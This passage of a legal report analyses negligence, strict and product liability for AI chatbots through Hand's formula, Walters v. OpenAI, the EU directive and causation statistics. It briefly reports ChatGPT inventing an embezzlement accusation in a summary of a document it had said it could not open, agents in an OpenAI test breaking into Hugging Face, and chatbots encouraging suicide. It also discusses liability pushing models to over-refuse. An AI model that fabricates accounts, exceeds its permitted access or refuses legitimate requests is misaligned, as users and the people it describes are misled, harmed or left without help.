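The result reverses if one unsafe answer in 200 leads to an injury, because deleting the instruction then prevents only $5 million of harm, less than it costs. The break-even point is about one in 180, and no developer could estimate the injury rate that precisely.

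The failure rates are also uncertain. The true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about one to nine percentage points, so at $5,000 of expected harm per unsafe answer, the benefit of deleting the instruction is between $2 million and $18 million. The precaution pays for itself only if the improvement is at least 2.75 points, so 200 reruns of each version are too few to tell whether it does. If 1,000 reruns of each gave the same failure rates, the range would narrow to between 3.4 and 6.6 points, all above the break-even point.

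A claimant may also choose which precaution to say the developer should have taken. Suppose the developer could have kept the instruction but added an exception for symptoms that may need urgent care. The table compares three precautions with the original system, again assuming that one unsafe answer in 100 causes an injury.

| Precaution | Unsafe answers prevented a year | Harm prevented | Burden |
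|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exception for urgent symptoms | 1,600 | $8 million | $2.2 million |
| Delete the instruction | 2,000 | $10 million | $5.5 million |
| Withdraw the chatbot | 2,400 | $12 million | The value of 37,600 good answers |

Reasonable care required adding the exception, not deleting the whole instruction. Deletion seemed to be required only when compared with doing nothing. Once the exception is in place, deletion would prevent another 400 unsafe answers and $2 million of harm, but at an extra cost of $3.3 million. Even if only one unsafe answer in 200 causes an injury, the exception prevents $4 million of harm for $2.2 million, so a developer who proves that deletion would have cost too much can still lose the case.

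Withdrawing the original chatbot would have been the right precaution if its good answers were worth less than about $320 each to the people who received them. Ramakrishnan thinks that counting such benefits to outsiders is one of the main advantages of negligence over stricter rules, under which a developer pays for the harm its model does but cannot collect payment for most of the good it does.

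In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand wrote that the burden was the only one of his formula's three factors that a court could ever measure, and that often it could not measure even that. Measurement is a little easier with learned systems, because developers can rerun a chatbot 1,000 times, which nobody could do with the events in New York harbour. But reruns measure only how often the chatbot gives unsafe advice. Medical evidence is still needed to estimate how often people follow that advice and how badly it harms them. The estimates must also be ones that a reasonable developer could have made before the release.

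### Industry custom

A developer may be liable for omitting a precaution even if nobody else in the industry took it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off the American east coast. A working radio would have brought them a storm warning in time to take shelter, but most tug owners did not yet supply radios. Hand still held the owners liable. He wrote that common practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

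Choi describes this as a shift from ordinary care, meaning how people usually behave, to reasonable care, meaning how they should behave. A reasonable AI developer would know every commonly used technique but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people have tried in practice. By that standard, the developer of the health chatbot probably did not have to monitor the model's internal signals with a probe. But it would be reasonable to expect the developer to send the chatbot a few hundred emergency messages before release, even if every rival had skipped that test, because it takes no new science.

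Courts usually judge doctors and lawyers by a more lenient standard, customary care, which makes them liable only for departing from the established practice of their field. The practice of a respectable minority school of thought counts as established. Choi thinks this standard arguably fits AI better, since AI methods change quickly and vary between uses. It would also make AI experts state the industry's customs in court, and would still impose liability for obviously unacceptable practices.

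Medicine has many thousands of independent practitioners and a long record of results, while a handful of companies build the leading models. If each of them releases health chatbots without testing how they handle emergencies, a standard of customary care would excuse them all. AI developers' customs are also new, so they may reflect haste more than experience.

An industry's custom is better evidence against a developer that ignores it than for one that follows it. If four of five competing health chatbots check outgoing messages for missed emergencies, the fifth company can hardly say that the check is impossible or ruinously expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators might go further for catastrophes. A developer whose carelessness caused one would pay extra damages if it had left out a specific precaution that even one comparable developer used and that might well have prevented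 the harm. Its directors and officers could be personally liable too. The proposal would give companies a reason to watch one another's safety work closely, but perhaps also to discourage rivals from adopting expensive precautions.

### Written standards

Many organisations now publish AI safety standards, and regulators can give these great weight. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a high-risk system that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

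American courts are less deferential in injury cases. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), Hurwitz and Lu survey a fairly small set of reported decisions on technologies that range from railways to digital platforms. Compliance with a standard almost never settles a case for the defendant, and failure to comply is rarely enough for the claimant. Judges often treat a standard first as a question of evidence, and ask whether it would help the jury or mislead it. The answer depends on several things:

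- what the party offering the standard wants to prove with it
- whether it applies to this defendant and this risk
- whether it reflects what people knew at the time
- whether an expert presents it using a reliable method

Suppose the chatbot's developer had followed a standard that requires companies to keep a register of risks and review it every three months. If the standard doesn't cover medical emergencies, following it is poor evidence of care about this danger, although an expert could cite the register to show that the company took safety seriously. The register could even help the claimant if it lists missed emergencies as a risk that nobody acted on.

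Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be particularly cautious about AI standards because organisations are writing them unusually early. In most industries, standards followed years of accidents and engineering experience. Choi made a related complaint in 2024 about the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework lists principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment", so a company can follow such guidelines and still release almost any chatbot.

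Legislators can give a standard much more legal force by writing it into a statute, because breaking a safety law can count as negligence in itself. Courts often apply this doctrine, called negligence per se, to traffic rules. If a law required health chatbots to pass a specified test on emergency messages, a claimant who showed that a chatbot hadn't passed would avoid most of the argument about reasonable care.

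### *Walters v. OpenAI*

A claimant who brings no evidence about reasonable care will usually lose, as the American radio host Mark Walters did against OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights organisation. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document. It replied that it could not open links, but after repeated requests it produced a summary saying that Walters was accused of embezzling the organisation's money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement, and Riehl established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

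Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. A brief filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025) records that the case survived two motions to dismiss, which test whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if true. It then failed at summary judgment, where a claimant needs evidence that could persuade a jury.

In Georgia, even a private person suing for defamation must prove at least ordinary negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's finding that the plaintiff, Walters, had no evidence of the procedures such a publisher would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations and led the industry in doing so, and Walters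 offered nothing in reply. The court also gave OpenAI credit for its many warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT because it knew that the model would sometimes state falsehoods. The court answered that no case treats publishers as negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. Under Walters's argument, a developer would be liable for every error its language model made, "no matter the care it took". The court held that this would be strict liability, whereas Georgia defamation law requires fault.

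The ruling leaves room for the argument that releasing a particular model was careless. Walters proved only that the probability of harm, P in Hand's formula, was above zero. He didn't estimate how often ChatGPT invents accusations against real people, how much harm they do, or what it would have cost to prevent them. A stronger claimant might have brought an expert to testify that a rival's model declined to summarise documents it couldn't open, or that a cheap change to ChatGPT's training or instructions could have made it keep refusing, as it did at first.

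Goldman questions the weight the court gave to OpenAI's lead over its competitors. A company that dominates its industry in effect sets the industry's standard, so it will nearly always meet that standard, while smaller firms without its resources may not. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* would have had a better defence if that court had asked only whether they were among the best-equipped in the trade. A company's lead over its rivals is some evidence of care, but a claimant could rebut it by pointing to an affordable precaution that the company had also failed to take.

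The case is a weak guide to what other courts will do. A single trial court decided it, and Walters would have lost even with good evidence of negligence. The court also held that he was a public figure, so he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. It held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, and Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that warnings will carry as much weight once people routinely trust AI with professional decisions. The user with the swollen leg trusted the chatbot and suffered a bodily injury.

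Later suits over deaths have raised the question of reasonable care more directly, but their early results did not answer it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to make one such suit wait for similar cases in state courts. The suit alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a man's killing of his mother and himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot used by a teenager, a Florida court refused in 2025 to dismiss the claims. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones before any jury could decide what reasonable care required.

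### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of carelessness, an inference lawyers call res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the window of an English warehouse onto a man in the street. The man could not say what the workers had done wrong, but the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, and left it to the owner to prove otherwise.

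American courts use two main versions of the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur. In the older one, the claimant shows that something under the defendant's exclusive control caused the injury. In the newer one, the claimant shows that accidents of this type ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks the older version is of little use for AI models, because a developer's degree of control over a model is a poor guide to whether the developer was careful. He prefers the newer version but finds it too vague, and proposes a more specific rule for models that malfunction.

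Under this rule, a claimant who proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury with no other evidence of breach. Examples include a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide, or one that agrees with a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, a violation of a clear expectation of safety, or a departure from what the developer specifically intended. In the milder form, the jury may infer negligence but doesn't have to. In the stronger form, the developer loses unless it proves that it was probably careful.

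Ramakrishnan believes most of these claimants could eventually find evidence of carelessness, but the search is expensive, and the prospect of it lowers the settlements they can get. Expert witnesses are also hard to find. Many people who understand the leading models have worked for the companies that make them and may still own shares. Independent testing organisations depend on the same companies for access to models. Walters lost partly because he had no expert to respond to OpenAI's expert.

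If claimants could prove breach from the malfunction alone, they might stop looking for internal documents about how a company weighed risks. Claimants who have to prove carelessness uncover such documents, and the publicity sometimes leads to product recalls or new regulation. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be wrong to make an injured person with a good claim pay for investigations that benefit everyone else. He adds that the first claimants against OpenAI have not lacked motivation to investigate, since several allege that the company compressed months of planned safety tests into one week. But those claimants sued without being able to rely on his rule, so their complaints are weak evidence of what people would do under it.

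A more serious objection is that some clear malfunctions happen despite all reasonable care. Ramakrishnan calls a malfunction a "powerful (if not conclusive) indication of negligence", reasoning that the developer either failed to use a precaution that would have revealed a highly significant risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This leaves out a developer who found a small remaining risk and reasonably judged that it was not worth removing.

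A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness the more care reduces malfunctions and the more common careless developers are. Suppose one warehouse in ten is careless, and careless warehouses drop barrels 100 times as often as careful ones. About 92 per cent of falling barrels then come from careless warehouses. Now suppose one chatbot developer in ten is careless, and careless developers' chatbots give unsafe advice 6 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for careful developers' chatbots. If all the developers have equally many users, only 40 per cent of the unsafe answers come from careless developers. If half of the developers are careless, the figure rises to 86 per cent. Nobody knows whether the true share of careless developers is closer to a tenth or a half.

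The milder form of the rule works fairly well despite this uncertainty. The developer can show the jury its tests, its failure rates and its reasons for rejecting further precautions, and the jury can decide that the malfunction was bad luck. A developer that kept no such records would struggle to defend itself, but it would deserve less sympathy. The stronger form is harder to defend for rare failures, because a careful developer would lose whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. Reruns could help a court tell culpable failures from unavoidable ones. If the model encourages suicide in a third of similar conversations, almost any competent test would have revealed the problem. But even a thorough test could have missed a failure that appears once in 100,000 reruns.

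Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. The same question arises for the health chatbot. A developer that adds the exception for urgent symptoms has done what Hand's formula requires, at least among the precautions in the table. Its chatbot will still give about 800 unsafe answers a year and injure about eight people, and if a court applies negligence law correctly, they will receive nothing from the developer.

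## The view that liability should not depend on avoidability

After the developer adds the exception for urgent symptoms, the chatbot still injures eight people a year. Supporters of strict liability would make the developer pay them, which at $500,000 each comes to $4 million a year. They argue that a company that runs a service knowing it will hurt a few users should bear the cost, rather than the users who happen to get the bad replies.

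### Errors that care cannot remove

The argument is strongest for a system that is safer than what it replaced. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, imagines a hospital that misdiagnoses 10 per cent of its cancer screenings and could halve that figure with an AI tool. Machines and people make different errors, so the doctors would have correctly diagnosed most of the patients the tool gets wrong. Out of 10,000 patients, the tool misdiagnoses 500 instead of 1,000. If its errors are unrelated to the doctors', the doctors would have misdiagnosed about 50 of those 500 and diagnosed the other 450 correctly. Those 450 patients can hardly call the hospital careless, because using the tool was the careful choice. Selbst describes such errors as "statistical certainties" built into the technology, and notes that no theory of negligence makes people liable for harm that greater care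 could not have prevented.

Selbst is concerned with the people who use AI tools, and objects to letting professionals escape their duty of care by "buying a fancier computer". He does not conclude that developers should be strictly liable. He would start with laws requiring tools that people can inspect and understand. Such laws might help a patient prove that a doctor should have noticed an error, but they would not help if nobody could have noticed it.

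Later replies have dealt mostly with proof. Geistfeld writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many scholars think AI is too opaque for claimants to prove negligence. He says mainstream theory treats this as a reason for strict liability, a conclusion he considers biased. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already judge car makers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and that a driver can be shown to be careless without anyone explaining the driver's brain. He is right about proof, but better proof would not help the 450 patients, because nobody was careless in their case.

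In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law classifies such activities as abnormally dangerous, meaning they are uncommon and create large risks even when done carefully, and applies strict liability to them.

Weil also argues that negligence law controls how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates the general point with a truck driver who takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call the choice negligent. If the driver had to pay for every injury, even after driving carefully, the extra risk would be a reason to avoid the prettier route. Similarly, a court would examine how the developer tested the chatbot, but probably not whether the chatbot should have handled 20,000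 conversations a year instead of 40,000.

Weil also argues that a claimant who proves that the developer skipped a safety test must still prove that the test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this causation requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the court held that if a careless act increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. But this rule helps only claimants who can prove carelessness.

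The break-in at Hugging Face gave supporters of strict liability a new example. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that some risk to computer systems will remain whatever safeguards developers use. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that juries would not have to decipher new research to decide what care was reasonable. He concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical danger rather than stolen data. The break-in is also a weak example of this remaining risk, because Porcaro says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If so, more care might have prevented the break-in, and a negligence claim could succeed.

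### Manufacturing and design defects

In some cases, product liability already does not depend on avoidability. In American law, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's blueprint, such as a flaw that makes one soda bottle explode. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. A design defect is a fault in the blueprint, so every unit has it. The claimant usually has to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, which makes the test similar to negligence. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect.

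The chatbot's 12 unsafe replies in 200 reruns look like manufacturing defects, such as bottles that explode, because the developer wanted every reply to be safe and most were. Ramakrishnan rejects the analogy because a manufacturing defect is a flaw in one particular item, not in a whole product line. All users of the chatbot get the same weights, instructions and sampling software, so anyone who sends this message faces the same 6 per cent risk. Ramakrishnan would therefore treat this kind of malfunction as a design defect.

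His view fits the technology better if the product is the chatbot and not each reply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida court treated the chatbot as the product. A learned system could still have a true manufacturing defect, for example if a faulty disk corrupted one server's copy of the weights. A tester could check for this by running the same message on an intact copy.

People injured by the original chatbot could argue that the exception for urgent symptoms was a reasonable alternative design. Once the developer adds the exception, the eight people still injured each year cannot make that argument. If no better design is affordable, the remaining 2 per cent failure rate is not a design defect under the usual test, and these eight recover nothing, just as they would in negligence. All eight could recover if the law treated each unsafe reply as a manufacturing defect.

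Product liability also covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. It would probably not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were taking part in OpenAI's own test.

### Infected blood in England

In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a judge in England's Queen's Bench Division rejected unavoidability as a defence. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products. When most of them were infected, doctors knew of the risk but could not avoid it, at first because the virus had not been discovered and later because there was no test for it. The claimants therefore sued under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 instead of in negligence. The Act, which implemented a 1985 European directive, makes producers liable for products that are less safe than people are entitled to expect in all the circumstances.

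The blood authorities argued that the impossibility of avoiding the risk was one of those circumstances. They said patients could expect all reasonable precautions but not perfectly clean blood. Mr Justice Burton disagreed, because the directive's purpose was to spare injured people from having to prove fault, and even a mild version of the authorities' test would have required a long investigation of what they could have done. Burton called the infected blood "non-standard", meaning it differed from what the producer intended to supply. The public had not accepted that some of the blood would be infected, since nobody had warned them. Doctors' knowledge was irrelevant because they had not told their patients.

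The authorities also relied on a defence for defects that no one could discover with the scientific knowledge of the time. Burton held that this defence ends once the general risk is known, even if no test can identify the infected bags.

On this reasoning, a developer could not defend itself by saying it had no way to predict which conversations would go wrong. The comparison is weaker on warnings, which Burton considered very important, because patients had no warning about the blood, while many chatbots display a notice that they make mistakes. But a general notice gives users little idea that the chatbot may tell one person in 50 to stay at home during an emergency.

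The judgment has limits as a precedent. Burton also found that, even if avoidability had mattered, the blood would still have counted as defective from March 1988 and the infection was discoverable from March 1990, so patients infected after the later date would have won anyway. According to Hansard (2001), the government did not appeal because it wanted to spare the claimants more uncertainty.

English judges have since retreated from Burton's position. The claimant in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken artificial hip, relied on the blood judgment, according to vLex's *A v National Blood Authority and Another (No. 1)* (2001). The High Court held instead that the level of safety people are entitled to expect may depend on how easily the producer could have removed the risk. It took a similar view in *Gee v DePuy* (2018). An English court could therefore consider a developer's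 evidence that it had no practical way to prevent the last 2 per cent of failures.

### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must pass national laws to put it into effect, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline. Britain has left the EU and keeps its 1987 Act.

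Under the directive, software now counts as a product unless it is free, open-source and supplied outside commercial activity. The preamble also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out. If a company builds a chatbot on another firm's model and a defect in the model makes the chatbot defective, both companies can be liable. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not harm to reputation, so it would not have helped Mark Walters with his complaint against OpenAI, which was about his reputation.

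Claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. Courts must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to hand over.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage.

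Once a defect is established, courts also presume that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

Telling someone with a swollen leg and breathlessness to rest and wait could well count as an obvious malfunction. The presumption about causation could then spare the user from having to prove that better advice would have brought treatment in time. But under the directive, the user could not prove a defect merely by showing that a better model was on sale or appeared later.

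Manufacturers still have a defence if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while it remained under their control. The health chatbot's developer would have little hope of proving this, since people already know that language models sometimes give bad medical advice. On Burton's reasoning, it would not matter that nobody could predict which replies would be bad, though his British judgment on the old directive does not bind EU courts.

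The defence is more plausible for a new kind of failure, such as the effects of training on insecure code before anyone had reported them. Victims of the unpredictable behaviour that worries Weil could therefore go without compensation under the directive. However, a manufacturer keeps control of software for as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that still runs the chatbot when researchers publish such an effect could lose the defence.

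### Lost benefits and over-cautious models

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it could close a worthwhile service whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them. If each of the chatbot's 39,200 good answers a year is worth $200, the total benefit is $7.8 million. Much of that goes to relatives and employers who pay nothing, and the developer can charge only $60 a conversation, which brings in $2.4 million. The exception for urgent symptoms costs $2.2 million and the eight injuries cost $4 million, so the service's benefit exceeds its total cost of $6.2 million. Under negligence, the developer pays only for the exception, which its revenue covers. Under strict liability, it also owes $4 million for the injuries, so it closes the service.

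The classic reply came from an English judge in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), who said that a dangerous machine "ought to be suppressed" if it cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it does. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that governments subsidise AI development that benefits outsiders. A subsidy of $4 million would keep the chatbot running.

Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not stop developers from making their models too cautious. Suppose a user asks for the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, but earns nothing extra when the answer helps, it has a reason to make the model refuse too often. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answers would remove that incentive, and it would be very hard to administer. Ramakrishnan admits that a negligence rule creates some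 of the same pressure, because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive. But under that rule, a developer that can justify giving the answer at least has a defence.

Existing doctrine also limits how far courts could extend strict liability without new legislation. Courts have generally applied the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. An influential American summary of the law also excludes activities in common use, which would probably rule out health chatbots. Legislators could make developers strictly liable for certain dangerous capabilities, but they would have to define those capabilities. Ramakrishnan asks whether the capability to attack power stations should count, or to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. He thinks legislators could draw the line only by judging how risky each capability is,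 as courts already do in negligence cases.

### Harms too large to pay for

Strict liability may also work badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with assets of $5 billion can choose between three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows the developer's expected costs, calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures. The last column assumes that a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

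| Programme | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

A self-interested developer picks the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence encourages developers to adopt the better programmes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. The comprehensive programme would be best for society because it prevents another $800 million of expected harm for $150 million. But if a court required it, the developer would be better off buying the basic programme and risking bankruptcy.

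In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) discusses requiring developers of advanced AI to carry liability insurance. If full cover were priced by risk, the premium would be about $2 billion under the basic programme and $200 million under the comprehensive one, so the developer would choose the latter. But insurers would have to sell $200 billion of cover, and Ramakrishnan doubts that they can anticipate all the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model.

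### Different rules for different harms

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes applying strict liability to all AI harms, partly because an AI treadmill is far less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Henderson also argues that no theory of tort law justifies different systems for injuries by AI and injuries by people. In Selbst's hospital example, strict liability for AI would compensate patients the tool misdiagnosed but not those whom careful doctors had misdiagnosed before. Supporters could reply that a developer can spread the cost of errors across many customers, but a large hospital group could do the same with its doctors' errors.

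In 2019, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argued that highly automated vehicles would put "overwhelming stress" on traditional tort law. Abraham is more optimistic about existing rules in his more recent work with Sharkey. *Untangling AI Liability* argues that these rules can handle many AI cases with little change, because courts can judge a defendant's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the model reached its output. The paper treats whether to have one rule or several as the harder problem. Over the centuries, the common law has moved from many specialised rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care. Abraham and Sharkey think AI needs more variety, with negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation applying to different uses and harms.

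This approach could combine the better arguments on both sides. Legislators could require insurance and impose strict liability for AI attacks on power stations, while leaving negligence to govern a doctor's use of a diagnostic tool. A health chatbot could come under a product rule like the EU's, which would make it easier for injured users to recover damages after an obvious malfunction. But the same general-purpose model might be used for all three, so the parties would often have to argue about which rule applied before arguing about the injury.

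## Which technical evidence answers which legal question

Someone injured by a learned system has to prove different things under different legal rules. Negligence requires proof of foreseeability, breach and causation. A product liability rule like the EU's requires proof of a defect and causation, and strict liability for a dangerous activity requires little beyond causation. Each technical test establishes one kind of fact, which may be strong evidence on one of these points and worthless on another.

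| Test | Fact it establishes | Legal element it bears on most | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | How often the finished system fails on this input | Defect | Why it fails, or whether anyone should have known |
| Ablation | How much one part changes the failure rate | Causation | Whether a careful developer would have suspected that part |
| Near-equal or rival model | Whether another model would have done better | Breach, or a defect in design | Anything about the developer's choice, if the tester has only one good reply |
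| Human reference | What a careful person does with the same information | Defect, or breach where the law sets a human standard | How carefully the developer worked before the release |
| Pre-release forecast | That a named kind of failure would occur in use | Foreseeability | Which user it would hurt, or failures nobody thought to name |

A rerun rate is most useful for proving a defect, because that requires evidence about the product but not about the people who made it. In negligence, the rate supplies only part of the probability in Hand's formula. It is also a poor defence on causation. If the log shows that a chatbot gave a user bad advice, the developer cannot argue that the chatbot probably did no harm because it fails only 6 per cent of the time.

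Ablation is suited to questions of causation because, like the but-for test, it compares the outcome with and without one decision. It helps prove breach only if the developer could reasonably have run the ablation before release, which is easy for an instruction but not for each of millions of training documents.

A rival model that meets the conditions for a fair comparison is evidence that the developer had a better choice. A near-equal model doesn't show this, because such models are, as Ganesh and colleagues put it, practically indistinguishable to whoever deploys them.

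The human reference is a test of the system's reply, so it suits rules about what people may expect of a product and rules, like the lane-keeping regulation, that use a careful driver as the standard. It can mislead in an ordinary negligence claim, because a careful reply does not excuse a careless developer, as in Ramakrishnan's mushroom example.

Only the forecast starts from what the developer could have known, provided that the model and the test messages were available before the release.

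### The probability that the answer would have been different

Suppose a court decides that the developer was careless to tell the chatbot to keep its answers short. The user must then show that the bad answer would probably not have come without that instruction. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. If x is the instruction and y is an unsafe answer,

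PN = P(no y without x | x and y both happened)

Nobody can observe this directly, because each conversation takes place either with the instruction or without it. But Tian and Pearl prove that an experiment can set a minimum:

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the rate of unsafe answers with the instruction divided by the rate without it. In the invented test those rates were 6 and 1 per cent, so RR is 6. At least 83 per cent of the unsafe answers would not have been given without the short-answer instruction.

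Counting conversations shows why this is a minimum. Out of 1,000 conversations, 60 go wrong with the instruction and ten go wrong without it. If all ten are among the 60, they would have gone wrong either way, and the instruction caused the other 50, or 83 per cent of the 60. But some of the ten may be conversations that go wrong only when the answer is long. In that case, fewer than ten of the 60 would have gone wrong anyway, and the instruction caused more than 50 of them, possibly all 60.

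The minimum depends on an assumption called exogeneity, which is that conversations with the instruction don't differ from those without it in any other way that affects the answer. Reruns meet this condition because the tester sends the same message to both versions. A comparison of real conversations from before and after the developer added the instruction might not, since users might have started asking about more serious complaints.

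The 83 per cent figure is exact, rather than a minimum, if the instruction never prevents an unsafe answer. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity. It is doubtful for a chatbot, because a longer answer gives the model more room for mistakes.

Courts have often asked whether the defendant's conduct at least doubled the risk, especially in cases about drugs and chemicals. The formula explains this rule, because a relative risk of two gives a minimum of 50 per cent. If exogeneity holds, any higher relative risk therefore satisfies the civil standard of "more likely than not". Tian and Pearl describe the rule as a conservative reading of that standard. A lower relative risk does not prove the claimant wrong. If deleting the instruction had reduced unsafe answers only from 6 to 4 per cent, the minimum would be 33 per cent, but the true figure could be anything up to 100.

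With a language model, the true probability of necessity depends partly on whether the reply without the instruction is generated with new random numbers or the original ones. With new numbers, that reply has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, so the probability of necessity is 99 per cent. With the original numbers, it is 83 per cent if the advice depends on a single token and the software uses the Gumbel-max method. An operator who had stored the random numbers could replace both estimates with a definite answer.

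The number of reruns matters too. With 12 failures in 200 and two in 200, the relative risk could plausibly be from 1.4 to 26, which puts the minimum between 26 and 96 per cent. The claimant has therefore not reliably shown that it exceeds 50 per cent. If 1,000 reruns of each version gave the same rates, the range would narrow to between 68 and 91 per cent.

The court must also compare the system with the version that due care would have produced. Under Hand's formula, due care meant adding an exception for urgent symptoms, which would have cut unsafe answers to 2 per cent. If the breach was the failure to add that exception, the relative risk is three and the minimum falls to 67 per cent.

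### From the bad answer to the injury

A better answer might not have saved the user, who could have ignored it or reached hospital too late. Suppose that 80 per cent of people would follow advice to seek emergency care, and that for 70 per cent of those injured after a delay, prompt treatment would have prevented the injury. If these chances are independent, the probability that the instruction caused the injury is at least

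0.83 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.47

Although each step is more likely than not, the whole chain may not be. If the court instead uses the 99 per cent figure for a fresh draw, the result is 55 per cent and the user wins. How the court treats random numbers could therefore decide the case. So could its way of reasoning, because a judge who considers each step separately would find for the user every time.

The 70 per cent has to come from medical studies, where exogeneity is much harder to achieve than in reruns. People who wait at home may have milder symptoms than people who hurry to hospital, which would make waiting look safer than it is. Random assignment would remove this bias, but no hospital would randomly assign patients with suspected clots to wait.

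Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how badly a simple comparison can mislead. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. Those rates suggest that the drug caused only one in eight of the deaths among people who took it. Outside the trial, where half of the patients choose the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

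The trial implies that if nobody took the drug, 14 of every 1,000 patients would die. Outside the trial, where half of patients don't take the drug, deaths among non-users already amount to 14 for every 1,000 patients, counting users and non-users together. That leaves no deaths that users would have suffered without the drug, so the drug caused every death among its users. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. But people who choose to ask a chatbot instead of a doctor may also differ from the average trial patient, and combining evidence from both settings can show causation that neither shows alone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) further narrows the possible range for the probability of causation by adding whatever is known about how the causes connect.

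### Choosing what to compare the outcome with

Even a perfect estimate of what would have happened does not settle which alternative matters. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) make that choice explicit in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Roughly, by their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than a default. People may disagree about the default, and Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition exposes such disagreements.

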